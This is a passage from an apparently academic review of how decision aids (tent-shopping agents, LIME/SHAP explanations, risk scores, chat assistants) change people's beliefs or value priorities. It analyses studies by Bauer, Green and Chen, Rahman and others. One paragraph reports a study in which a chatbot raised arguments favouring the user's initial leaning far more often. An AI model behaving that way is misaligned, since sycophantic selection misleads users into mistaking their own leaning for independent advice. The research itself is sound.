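The ranking could explain these choices even if shoppers' weights didn't change. Tents that did well on the covered attributes came near the top, and shoppers who stop looking early will tend to pick one of those. How long shoppers looked depended on why they thought the agent covered those attributes. Those who read that other consumers considered the attributes important looked at an average of 7.75 tents in 63 seconds. Those who read that the selection was random looked at 9.00 tents in 82 seconds, and those who read that other consumers considered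 the attributes unimportant looked at 9.64 in 84 seconds.

A follow-up provides better evidence that the weights changed. After the shopping trip, participants chose between pairs of tents without an agent or a ranking. Shoppers whose preferences the agent had affected showed a 48% greater preference for the attributes it had covered than for those it had left out. This figure describes people who had already responded to the agent, so it may overstate the lasting effect on shoppers in general. The follow-up also tested the same kind of product, soon after the shopping trip. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found a shift in general value priorities after a conversation with an assistant, but it had faded by the next task.

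### Why coverage could raise an attribute's weight

Murray and Häubl consider three explanations. One is *priming*, in which answering a question about durability makes the shopper think of durability again when choosing. They cite an experiment by Mandel and Johnson (2002), who put pennies or clouds in the background of an online sofa shop. Shoppers who saw pennies preferred cheaper, less comfortable sofas than shoppers who saw clouds.

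Another explanation is that a ranked list makes the attributes behind the ranking easy to use, much as numbers were easier to compare than words in the experiments on quantification fixation. Russo (1977) found that a list of products sorted by unit price led shoppers to give more weight to unit price.

The remaining explanation is *inference from inclusion*. Shoppers assume that a retailer knows what its customers care about and would not ask about something trivial. Many haven't decided how much durability matters in a tent, so they take the question as evidence of what other buyers want and adjust their own priorities to match.

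Murray and Häubl favour this last explanation, arguing that only inference predicts that the effect will disappear when shoppers face no trade-off. That argument is weak because if one tent is better on everything, a change in weights will not alter the choice, whatever caused the change. The follow-up is more informative. Shoppers made those choices without a ranked list, and priming normally wears off quickly, although a shopper who had thought about a primed attribute might go on caring about it. The evidence therefore leans towards inference but does not rule out the alternatives.

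When a tool includes an attribute, people may draw inferences that change their beliefs as well as their weights. A shopper who sees durability listed for tents may conclude that tents must vary a lot in durability, which is a new belief about the facts. Another may conclude that experienced campers care about durability and decide to care about it too, which changes a weight. Either inference is sensible only if the designers chose the attributes for their importance. Murray and Häubl list other common reasons. A tool may cover an attribute because the data exist for every product, because it is easy to express as a number, or because the seller wants buyers to think about it. A job site that filters by salary and commuting distance may do so only because employers supply those two facts.

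Gaps in a comparison can have a similar effect. The chapter reports that Kivetz and Simonson (2000) found that people give more weight to attributes for which every option has information. People then interpret the missing details in a way that supports the choice they have already made. Liu and Karahanna (2017) found in *Effects of Online Product Reviews on Attribute Preference Construction* that characteristics of customer reviews influenced preferences for attributes more than the attributes' relevance to the decision did.

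### What a list of contributions shows

Many prediction tools now show how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. The two most common methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both explain one prediction at a time by splitting the difference between that prediction and an average prediction into a positive or negative amount for each attribute.

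Suppose a model predicts the price per square metre of a flat in a city where the average is €9,600. The explanation might list +€500 for the balcony, +€650 for the district and −€300 for the age of the building, which gives a prediction of €10,450. LIME estimates these amounts by running many slightly altered copies of the flat's data through the model and fitting a simple sum to the results, with the most weight on the copies closest to the real flat. SHAP divides credit for the prediction among the attributes by estimating how much each one adds to different combinations of the others. The two methods can give slightly different amounts for the same flat, but users read them in the same way.

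The €500 is a *predictive weight*, which is how much a difference on one attribute changes the estimate of an outcome. It can be right or wrong about the housing market. The weights in the additive model are *value weights*, which are how much each attribute should matter to a person. Facts about the market can't determine how much price should matter to someone who also wants to live near their parents.

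A change in either kind of weight can change a decision, but only a change in value weights is reweighting. A buyer who learns that balconies add more to prices than they thought has a new belief about the facts, like the job seeker who learns that Job A allows two days at home. Software that labels each attribute's contribution "importance" makes it easier to confuse the two kinds of weight.

### Investors who counted one trait twice

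*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested what people learn from such explanations. In the first study, 607 laypeople played an investment game. Each investor had 10 units of money and could keep them or invest them with a borrower. If the borrower repaid, the investor ended up with 20 units, and otherwise with nothing. The borrowers were real people who had already made their decisions, and investors saw ten traits of each one, such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness.

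Participants first decided, without help, whether to invest in each of ten borrowers. For the next 20 borrowers, one group saw a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and the other saw the same prediction with LIME's estimate of how much each trait contributed to it. Both groups then judged the original ten borrowers again, without help. The researchers inferred each trait's weight from how strongly it affected the decision to invest.

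| Trait | Contribution shown by LIME | Effect of explanations on its weight while visible | Effect after they were gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strongly negative at high levels | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strongly positive at high levels | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost none | −45% | No significant change |

These percentages are changes relative to the starting weight, beyond the effect of the bare prediction. Competitiveness started with much less weight than agreeableness, so its percentages make the changes look larger than they were. The bare predictions had no significant lasting effect on any trait.

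When the explanations matched what investors already believed, their effect lasted. Investors had already treated competitiveness as a bad sign and patience as a good one, and they still gave both traits more weight after the explanations stopped. Agreeableness had been by far their most important trait. They relied on it less while they could see that the model hardly used it, then went back to relying on it as before.

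The explanations made decisions worse. While the aid was available, investors with explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions. Much of the difference came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, investors with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those without. The prediction already reflected competitiveness, so these investors were in effect counting it twice. In the final round, when neither group had the aid, the explanation group still made the more profitable choice less often, 56.5% of the time compared with 62.7%.

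The study mainly changed how much weight investors gave to traits as predictors of repayment. Investors use the traits to estimate the odds of repayment, but how good those odds must be depends on their attitude to risk. An investor who cares only about average winnings should invest whenever repayment is more likely than not, while a cautious one may want better odds. The analysis allowed each person's general willingness to invest to differ between rounds, so greater caution would not show up as extra weight on competitiveness. But the researchers inferred the weights from choices, so they cannot rule out that some investors became less willing to trust competitive people with their money, whatever the odds.

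### Property experts and the wrong city

The second study by Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly. In it, 153 people from the German property industry estimated the asking prices of real flats. The flats differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the district's share of Green voters. The experts first used sliders to enter how many euros per square metre each attribute added or took away. They then priced eight flats with no aid, a prediction alone, or a prediction with SHAP contributions, and afterwards repeated the slider task unaided.

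Experts with no aid changed their slider settings by €166 on average, and those with bare predictions by €165. Experts who saw contributions changed theirs by €299. To find out how far they moved towards the model, the researchers treated each new belief as a mixture:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × contribution shown

The lower *a* is, the more the expert has adopted the model's figure. Explanations increased the influence of the model's figures by about 25 percentage points and reduced the influence of the old beliefs by about as much.

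The pull also depended on whether the explanation agreed with what the expert already thought. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if both treated a balcony as raising the price. The table gives the estimated pull, where 0 means the contribution had no influence and higher figures mean more influence.

| Expert's confidence in the old belief | Explanation had the opposite sign | Explanation had the same sign |
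|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 (difference could be chance) |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Confident and unconfident experts learned about equally from explanations that matched their beliefs, but confident experts largely discounted explanations that did not. Bauer and colleagues call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits existing beliefs. Some discounting could be reasonable, since an experienced agent might take a surprising figure as a sign that the model is unreliable. Still, a firm that uses explanations to correct its staff's mistakes should expect the least progress with staff who are confident and wrong.

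Finally, the experts priced one flat, without any aid, in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The earlier explanations had covered only Frankfurt and Cologne, where a high share of Green voters had added about €652 per square metre to the model's predictions and a low share had taken off about €613.

| District in Chemnitz | Earlier had no aid | Earlier saw bare predictions | Earlier saw explanations |
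|---|---|---|---|
| Few Green voters | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| Many Green voters | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

Experts who had seen explanations priced the two kinds of district almost €3,000 apart, while those who had never had any aid priced them about €500 apart. The larger gap came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most. Each average is based on a few dozen people at most, and the evidence for the districts with many Green voters is weaker (p < 0.1). Overall, the experts' estimates did not become significantly more or less accurate.

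Only the predictive weights changed here. The experts earned money for accurate estimates, and nobody asked them how much price should matter compared with anything else. Similar results for a tool that informs a decision about values would not by themselves show that people had reweighted their values. Häubl and Murray's tent experiment comes closer to showing this, because weight and durability matter to campers when they use a tent, and shoppers did trade them off differently. But the experiment did not hold shoppers' beliefs about tents fixed, so some of the change may have come from new beliefs.

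### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can include an attribute and give it as a reason for its recommendation in the same sentence. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested such sentences on 529 people choosing instant coffee or a hotel. Participants first stated which features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool. They then chose from four matching products, two of which had sustainable packaging or an environmental certificate.

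Every product came with a short explanation by a language model. For one group, the explanations covered only the features people had asked for. For a second group, the sustainable products also carried a badge and a plain statement, for example that the hotel was "also recommended for its Green Key certification". Adding these left choices essentially unchanged, although people rated the explanations more favourably. In two other groups, which saw the same badge with different wording, 69% chose a sustainable product when the text described the benefit to the planet, and 67% when it described other customers choosing the product for that reason.

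A plain mention was therefore not enough, unlike coverage by the tent agent. The tent shoppers had to state how much they cared about each covered attribute, and their answers determined the ranking. In Halimeh and colleagues' studies, sustainability was an extra reason given for products that already matched people's wishes. Being asked about an attribute may affect its weight more than reading about it, but establishing that would require an experiment that varies the two separately. The wording that did work also included information the plain version lacked, such as what a certificate achieves or what other guests do. Its effect could therefore have come from new beliefs or persuasion, as well as from people giving the environment more weight as a value.

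A chat assistant's choice of what to include can also depend on who is asking. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, in which a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. A user who assumes an argument is important because the chatbot raised it may then mistake their own leaning for independent advice. This also makes an assistant harder to check than the tent agent, which asked everyone in a group about the same two attributes, because an investigator would need to compare replies to users who lean in different directions.

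Language models can also put LIME or SHAP contributions into ordinary prose. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes a study which found that such summaries made explanations sound more plausible without making them more transparent. Some users accepted the summaries at face value, and others dismissed them when they contradicted the users' existing beliefs about the data. The dismissals resemble the confirmation bias in Bauer and colleagues' experiments, though the study of summaries did not measure changes in weights.

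Leaving an attribute out has drawbacks too. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that shopping assistants should help people form preferences, because first-time buyers rarely know which features will matter to them. The paper assumes in its user model that a single action by the assistant, such as an explanation or an example, is enough to create a preference about a feature, but acknowledges that real preferences may take several exchanges to form and may change again. Someone buying a first tent might not think about condensation until an assistant mentions it, and might not know how much it matters until they have slept in the tent.

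## Separating a change in priorities from a change in beliefs

The experts who priced flats for Bauer and colleagues only had to make an estimate, so the researchers could measure their beliefs directly. A judge's decision about release is harder to interpret because a software prediction can change either the judge's estimate of risk or the weight the judge gives to that risk.

Suppose a judge detains any defendant whose *perceived risk* is above 50%. Perceived risk is the judge's own estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or face a new arrest. The judge puts one defendant at 45%, and so would release them. Then the judge sees a *risk score*, a tool's numerical prediction of the same outcome. The judge will now detain the defendant if the score raises the estimate to 55%, or if the estimate stays at 45% but the score makes the judge more cautious and the cut-off drops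 to 40%.

The two changes can also offset each other. If the score lowers a judge's estimate of another defendant's risk from 55% to 45%, and also lowers the judge's cut-off for detention from 50% to 40%, the judge detains that defendant either way and the score seems to have had no effect.

Green and Chen point out that earlier experiments could not separate a change in priorities from a change in beliefs. In one of them, law students who saw a risk score gave a longer sentence to a high-risk defendant and a shorter sentence to a low-risk defendant than students who saw no score.

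Risk scores change people's beliefs about defendants, and by different amounts for different defendants. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 lay people each predict the risk posed by 25 defendants. They measured a score's influence by how far it moved the average prediction towards the score. If people without the score average 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it average 42%, its influence is 12/20, or 0.6. Scores pulled predictions upwards about 26% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. A tool could therefore widen the racial gap in detention by changing only people's beliefs about risk.

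### What the cut-off measures

A judge who wants to minimise expected harm has to compare two mistakes, detaining someone who would have caused no trouble and releasing someone who goes on to offend or miss court. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the cut-off from the costs of these mistakes. If D is the cost of a needless detention and R is the cost of a bad release, the judge should detain when perceived risk exceeds

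p* = D / (D + R)

The cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 33% if a bad release is twice as bad as the other mistake. It therefore reflects how much weight the decision-maker gives safety relative to liberty. If the cut-off falls while their beliefs stay the same, they are giving safety more weight.

The cut-off can also fall because the judge wants to avoid blame. McLaughlin and Spiess add a cost, such as an audit or public criticism, for a judge who releases someone against the tool's advice and turns out to be wrong. If that cost is as large as D and R, the cut-off drops from 50% to 33%. McLaughlin and Spiess count this as a change in preferences, but the judge still gives the same relative weight to liberty and safety, the two values the court is supposed to balance.

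### One group estimates and another decides

To measure beliefs and decisions separately, Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group of 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial, and the other 1,100 considered applications for government home improvement loans. Lending, like pretrial detention, involves a trade-off, because refusing a loan avoids a possible default but withholds help from a low-income household.

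The researchers used real records to build two prediction models, a pretrial model based on 47,141 released defendants and a loan model based on 45,218 home improvement loans. The models were about as accurate as similar tools in use. If the pretrial model compared a defendant who later missed court or faced a new arrest with one who did neither, it would rate the first as riskier about 67% of the time. For loans, the figure was 69%.

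Participants read short profiles drawn from 300 cases in their setting. Half the participants also saw the model's risk score, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with no recommendation. Three quarters of the participants made yes-or-no decisions about 30 cases each. The other quarter predicted the risk in 40 cases each and could earn up to an extra dollar for accuracy.

Green and Chen had some participants predict risk and others make decisions. For each case, they averaged about 18 predictions from people who saw the risk score and a similar number from people who did not, and used the average from the matching group as the perceived risk behind each decision. Asking everyone for both a prediction and a decision would have been simpler, but a question about risk draws attention to risk, and the researchers suspected that the score did the same. The question would have made people without a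 score think about risk too, so the comparison could have missed the score's effect.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a decision to its possible causes. The odds of detention are the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. Leaving out adjustments for harsher participants, for cases that drew harsher decisions and for progress through the task, the model is

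log(odds) = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown

Here *risk* is perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and *shown* is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 otherwise. If the score changes only beliefs, c and d should both be zero, because people will treat a perceived risk of 30% the same way wherever the estimate came from. A positive c means people who see the score are harsher even when perceived risk is zero. A positive d means the decisions of people who see it depend more strongly on perceived risk.

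### Predictions improved without better loan decisions

The score made predictions more accurate in both settings, and in the loan setting it also made them much lower.

| | Defendants: no score | Defendants: score shown | Loans: no score | Loans: score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

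People who saw the score thought default 14 points less likely, so they should have rejected fewer applicants. Instead, their rejections were one point higher, a difference that could be chance. Someone who compared only the loan decisions would therefore wrongly conclude that the score did nothing. The regression shows how the relation between perceived risk and decisions differed between people who saw the score and those who didn't.

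| Coefficient | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| a: starting level, no score | −2.74 | −4.15 |
| b: effect of ten points of risk, no score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| c: change in starting level with the score | −1.14 | +0.74 |
| d: change in the effect of risk with the score | +0.27 | +0.05 (could be chance) |

For a defendant at 30% perceived risk, the log-odds of detention without the score are −2.74 + 3 × 0.60 = −0.94, or a 28% chance. With the score, they are −2.74 − 1.14 + 3 × (0.60 + 0.27) = −1.27, or a 22% chance. Green and Chen publish the fitted chances for the whole range of risk.

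| Perceived risk | Detained: no score | Detained: score shown | Rejected: no score | Rejected: score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the pretrial setting, people who saw the score were more lenient at low perceived risk and harsher at high perceived risk. The chance of detention was about 6 percentage points lower at 30% perceived risk and about 9 points higher at 60%. In the loan setting, people who saw the score were harsher at every level, and more than twice as likely to reject an applicant at 30%. Green and Chen don't know why the settings differed. They suggest that people already think about risk when they decide on detention, so the score only amplified that concern, whereas in lending the concern had been weaker until the score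 raised it.

The coefficients also give a rough estimate of the cut-off, the level of perceived risk at which each decision becomes more likely than not. It barely moved for detention, from 46% to 45%, but fell from 69% to 52% for loans. By the cost formula, a default went from about 0.45 times as bad as refusing a sound borrower to about 0.9 times as bad. The loan cut-offs are extrapolations, because 97% of the risk estimates made with the score were no higher than 46%. Still, the results suggest a change in the trade-off rate for loans but not for pretrial detention.

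### Simulated effects on defendants and borrowers

Green and Chen wanted to know how much the new decision patterns mattered, apart from the new beliefs. Nobody in the experiment had the new beliefs and the old patterns, so the researchers simulated that combination by applying their fitted models to 4,375 other defendants and 4,231 other loan applicants.

The simulated rejection rate for loans was 22.2% without a score. It would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only beliefs, but it was 23.2% when the new decision pattern was also included. The new pattern therefore raised the rejection rate by 8.3 percentage points, more than cancelling the reduction from better predictions.

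The new pretrial pattern reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants had rated white defendants as lower risk on average, and a steeper response to risk helps low-risk defendants most.

Participants who saw a risk score did not report different priorities from those who didn't. After participants had made their decisions, Green and Chen asked them to divide 100 points among four considerations, according to how much a judge or loan officer should value each. In the pretrial setting, those who had seen the score gave 29.9 points to keeping dangerous people off the streets and 26.7 to the defendant's freedom, while those who had not gave 30.9 and 25.8. In the loan setting, participants gave the applicant's likelihood of paying 39.3 points with the score and 41.0 without it.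 None of these differences was statistically significant, though in both settings participants who had seen the score were slightly less supportive of basing decisions on risk.

Green and Chen conclude that people didn't notice how the score had affected them. That is plausible, because the question was about what officials should value in general, and people's ratings of importance often predict their trade-offs poorly. But participants would also have given the same answers if their priorities had never changed.

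### Less scatter can look like more weight

The pretrial results reliably describe behaviour. Green and Chen ran a trial version in December 2019 and repeated it in May 2020, with about 250 people each time and the same 100 defendants. The detention rates for individual defendants correlated at 0.97 across the two runs, and the relation between perceived risk and detention did not detectably change. It is still uncertain whether a steeper response to risk means that people gave risk more weight.

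Green and Chen measured perceived risk by averaging other people's predictions. The participant deciding a case may have a very different estimate, since predictions for the same case typically varied with a standard deviation of about 22 points. When everyone sees the same score, their estimates may converge, and decisions will then follow the average more closely even if nobody's priorities have changed.

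An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every participant detains anyone whose risk they privately estimate at above 45%, whether or not they see the score. Suppose also that these estimates are normally distributed around the group average, and that seeing the score reduces their standard deviation from 22 points to 15.

| Average perceived risk | Detained: estimates vary by 22 points | Detained: estimates vary by 15 points | Change in the example | Change Green and Chen found |
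|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 16% | −9 points | −6 points |
| 60% | 75% | 84% | +9 points | +9 points |

The example roughly reproduces the pretrial results with a fixed cut-off and no change in priorities. Green and Chen do not discuss this explanation. They could test it with their data by comparing how much predictions varied with and without the score. The 22-point figure they publish doesn't settle the question because it is an average over both conditions.

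In a logistic regression, the estimated coefficient is the true effect of a factor divided by the unexplained variation in the decisions. *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) illustrates this with the promotion of biochemists to associate professor. Each extra article appeared to raise a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%. But if women's careers varied more for reasons missing from the data, all their coefficients would shrink by the same proportion. Once Allison allowed for this, the remaining differences between men and women could have been due to chance.

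The pretrial coefficients have the pattern Allison warns about. With the score, the starting level goes from −2.74 to −3.88 and the effect of risk from 0.60 to 0.87. Both become about 1.4 times as large, as they would if the only change were a fall in unexplained variation. Because both grow by about the same factor, the estimated cut-off hardly moves.

Allison's remedy requires a second factor whose true effect is the same in both groups, for comparison, but Green and Chen's main regression has only one factor, perceived risk. Comparing how well models fit the data may not show whether the effects really differ, either. Williams, in a handout also called *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, refitted the biochemist data with a model that treats the differences between men and women as real differences in effects. It fit exactly as well as Allison's model, which treats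 them as differences in unexplained variation.

A fall in unexplained variation could reflect a change in priorities. If the score leads people to ignore other considerations, such as the type of offence or their sympathy for the defendant, their decisions will follow risk more closely because risk has gained weight relative to those considerations. But the regression gives the same result if people merely agree more about the risk, which would be a change in beliefs.

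In an appendix on alternative explanations, Green and Chen consider whether the score made people more confident in their estimates. They reject this explanation because participants who saw the score did not report more confidence, and because confidence could not explain why rejections rose at every level of risk in the loan setting. These arguments don't rule out the possibility that the score reduced scatter in estimates about defendants. People can come to agree with one another without feeling any surer, and the cause may differ between the two settings. Green and Chen add that greater confidence would in any case make risk influence detention more strongly. That is true, and the wider racial gap would matter just as much to the defendants. But the cause of the gap affects what a court should do about it, because a judge who has better information and the same priorities is using the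 tool as intended.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model offers another explanation for the steeper response. If people read a high score as advice to detain and a low score as advice to release, and dislike making mistakes that go against advice, they will become harsher with high-risk defendants and more lenient with low-risk ones. The model fits the loan results poorly, because most applicants got low scores, which should have made people more willing to approve them.

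### The same fear in smaller numbers

Reduced scatter can't explain the loan results either. If people had merely agreed more about each applicant, they would have rejected fewer applicants well below the cut-off, but they rejected more. The loan results therefore look like stronger evidence of reweighting, but that reading takes participants' percentages at face value.

Only about 15% of the 300 borrowers had defaulted. Participants without the score put the average risk at 38.5%, so they may have been using the percentage scale loosely, with "40%" meaning "somewhat risky". Participants who saw the score learned that the tool rated most applicants much lower, and lowered their own estimates to match. They could have done this while still feeling that the same applicants were somewhat risky.

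The published coefficients fit this explanation. Without the score, the average perceived risk was 38.5%, and a typical participant would reject an applicant at that level about 14% of the time. With the score, the average was 24.3%, and the chance of rejection at that level was also about 14%. (Overall rejection rates were higher, because some participants and cases were far from typical.) If people given the score used "24%" for the same feeling of risk that others called "38%", they would appear much more risk-averse even though their attitude to risk had not changed. Green and Chen's account is also possible, but it would require a coincidence in which people became more cautious by almost exactly the amount needed to offset their lower estimates.

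The people who made decisions may also have paid less attention to the score than those who made predictions, who earned more money for accuracy. Green and Chen reject this explanation in the appendix. They note that nearly half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell became no less likely to be rejected. For a change in beliefs to explain this, they argue, the score would have had to lower risk estimates among those who made predictions and raise them among those who made decisions.

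That doesn't follow, because even if the decision-makers' estimates had hardly moved, chance alone would have raised rejection rates for about half of the applicants. Each rate rested on only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without. But the decision-makers did not ignore the score altogether, since applicants whose perceived risk fell most also tended to do better in the decisions. They may have learned from the score which applicants were riskier than others without accepting that default was less likely overall.

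Some evidence also supports Green and Chen. Participants had a financial reason to report their real estimates, and the scores made those estimates considerably more accurate. The participants who made decisions saw the same scores. If they understood that an applicant had a 20% chance of default and still turned the applicant down as readily as they would have at 40%, they were treating default as a worse outcome than before.

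Researchers could separate these explanations by telling everyone at the start that about 15 in 100 borrowers default. People with and without the score would then use the percentage scale in a similar way. If those who saw the score still rejected more applicants at the same perceived risk, a difference in how the two groups use the scale would be a much less likely explanation.

Green and Chen also discuss the possibility that the score made people think less of a loan's benefits instead of making them more averse to default. They consider this unlikely and add that the effect on applicants would be similar. The distinction matters for a study of priorities. Someone who now doubts that home repairs help a family has changed a belief, while someone who thinks the repairs would help just as much but cares less about helping has changed a weight. The regression can't separate the two because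 Green and Chen measured beliefs about risk but not about benefits.

Whichever explanation is right, the loan experiment shows that better predictions do not always lead to the decisions an agency expects. An agency that introduced the tool to approve more of the borrowers likely to repay would have been disappointed. The participants were lay people deciding about strangers on a screen, and no applicant had anything at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller among professionals.

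### Asking one person for both

Many of these doubts arise because the estimates and the decisions came from different people. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected both from the same 227 radiologists, who examined chest X-rays, gave the probability of each abnormality on a slider, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients with and without an AI prediction, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would not remember their earlier answers.

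With data like these, a researcher can compare each radiologist's decisions with their own estimates and calculate a cut-off with and without the AI. The researcher would then not mistake convergence between radiologists for a change in priorities. Agarwal and colleagues studied how well radiologists combine an AI prediction with their own evidence, and found that they often do it badly. They model each radiologist as having a fixed ratio between how bad a false alarm is and how bad a missed abnormality is, which assumes that the AI doesn't change priorities.

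Asking radiologists for a probability likely has little effect on their decisions, because their job already involves judging how likely a disease is. Someone deciding whether to approve a loan or release a defendant may not think in probabilities until a researcher asks. Asking everyone would make people who don't see the risk score pay more attention to risk, so the study would probably understate the score's effect. Researchers could collect all the decisions before asking for estimates, but participants might then choose estimates that justify their decisions. Researchers could also ask a random half of the participants for probabilities, then compare the two halves' decisions to measure the effect of asking.

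## Measuring value priorities before and after a conversation with an assistant

Green and Chen inferred people's priorities from their decisions, so any uncertainty about beliefs made the priorities uncertain too. A researcher can instead ask people what they value in general, before and after they talk to an assistant. Someone who learns that a job allows two days a week at home has a new belief about that job, but no reason to say that wealth now matters more to them in general. If their answer does change, new facts about the job are an unlikely cause.

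In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues measured people's value priorities before and after they discussed dilemmas with assistants that made no recommendations. They used a standard questionnaire based on a theory of how values relate to one another.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. His original 1992 theory included ten. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided these into 19 narrower values and tested the revised theory on 6,059 people in ten countries. Researchers often combine the values into four groups.

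| Group | What it covers | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to Change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Personal |
| Self-Enhancement | Success in the eyes of others, power over people and resources | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Social |
| Self-Transcendence | The welfare of people close to oneself, of everyone else and of nature | Social |

The values form a circle in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. Openness to Change is opposite Conservation, and Self-Enhancement is opposite Self-Transcendence. Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle to the continuous range of colours, which people can divide in different places. In the example of the two job offers, higher pay mainly serves Self-Enhancement, and time with family mainly serves Self-Transcendence.

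The questionnaire consists of short portraits of people. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not at all like me") to 6 ("very much like me"), as *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) explains for an older version. The revised version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values.

Some people give high ratings to almost everything. Someone who rates every portrait 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every portrait 3, because neither puts any value above another. Schwartz therefore recommends *centring* the scores, which means subtracting a person's average rating from their score for each value. Rahman and colleagues then combined the centred scores into one measure of personal against social focus:

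score = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

The letters stand for the four groups of values, and each multiplier is the number of portraits in that group. A positive score means the person puts personal values first. Two values on the borders between groups, humility and *face* (protecting one's public image), count towards the person's average but not towards the score.

In this invented example, a participant rates each of the three Self-Enhancement portraits one point higher after a conversation and changes nothing else.

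| | Rating before | Centred before | Rating after | Centred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to Change | 4.50 | +0.50 | 4.50 | +0.34 |
| Self-Enhancement | 3.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 | −0.16 |
| Conservation | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 | −0.16 |
| Self-Transcendence | 4.60 | +0.60 | 4.60 | +0.44 |
| Personal minus social | | −0.44 | | −0.01 |

The participant's ratings for Self-Transcendence don't change, but the centred score falls from 0.60 to 0.44. Centring subtracts the participant's average rating from every score, and higher ratings for Self-Enhancement raised that average from 4.00 to 4.16. A fall in one centred score is therefore poor evidence that someone cares less about that value. The personal-minus-social score doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the same average from both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged. It rises by 0.43 with or without centring.

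### Three dilemmas and a "thinking partner"

Rahman and colleagues recruited 200 participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and assigned 50 each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a control group. Everyone completed three rounds, and only the second involved AI. In each round, participants read a dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the poster, and answered a third of the questionnaire.

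The researchers chose three dilemmas in which personal and social values supported different actions. In one, someone has an offer of a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner likes where they live now. In another, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old pays half the household's rent and does most of the caring for a disabled sibling, but has signed a lease two hours away. The order of the dilemmas varied between participants.

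Because the questionnaire was split into thirds, nobody rated the same portrait twice. In an earlier check on 100 people, scores from each third correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the full version. However, average scores for the two personal value groups differed between thirds by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the shifts the experiment later found. This could not create a difference between participants who used an assistant and those who didn't, because each group of participants received the same mix of thirds in every round.

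All three assistants had the same instructions, which told them to act as a neutral thinking partner and named no values. Each conversation began with the same ready-made message asking what was worth weighing, so that participants did not start by revealing which way they leaned. They then typed freely and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

The control group saw the same screen without a box to type in. They read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers made by merging responses from the same three models. It restated the facts and considerations in the dilemma without adding any. The experiment therefore had no group without AI-written advice.

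### Higher ratings for success and power

All four groups began slightly on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the three groups that had used an assistant were on the personal side. Compared with the control group, scores rose by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) with ChatGPT, 0.38 points (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 points (0.37) with Gemini. A shift of 0.51 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of participants to about the 70th. It is also about as large as the change in the invented example, where one person rated three portraits a point higher.

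Most of the shift came from Self-Enhancement. Its centred score rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group, which by itself adds 0.23 to 0.25 to the overall score. Centred scores for Self-Transcendence fell, largely as a side effect of the centring described above. The uncentred ratings dropped by only 0.01 to 0.20, while participants' average rating across all the portraits rose by 0.07 to 0.26. Participants identified more with portraits of someone who wants success, influence or wealth, but didn't report a comparable loss of concern for others. This can still be a change in priorities, since one value can gain weight relative to another even if people care about both at least as much as before.

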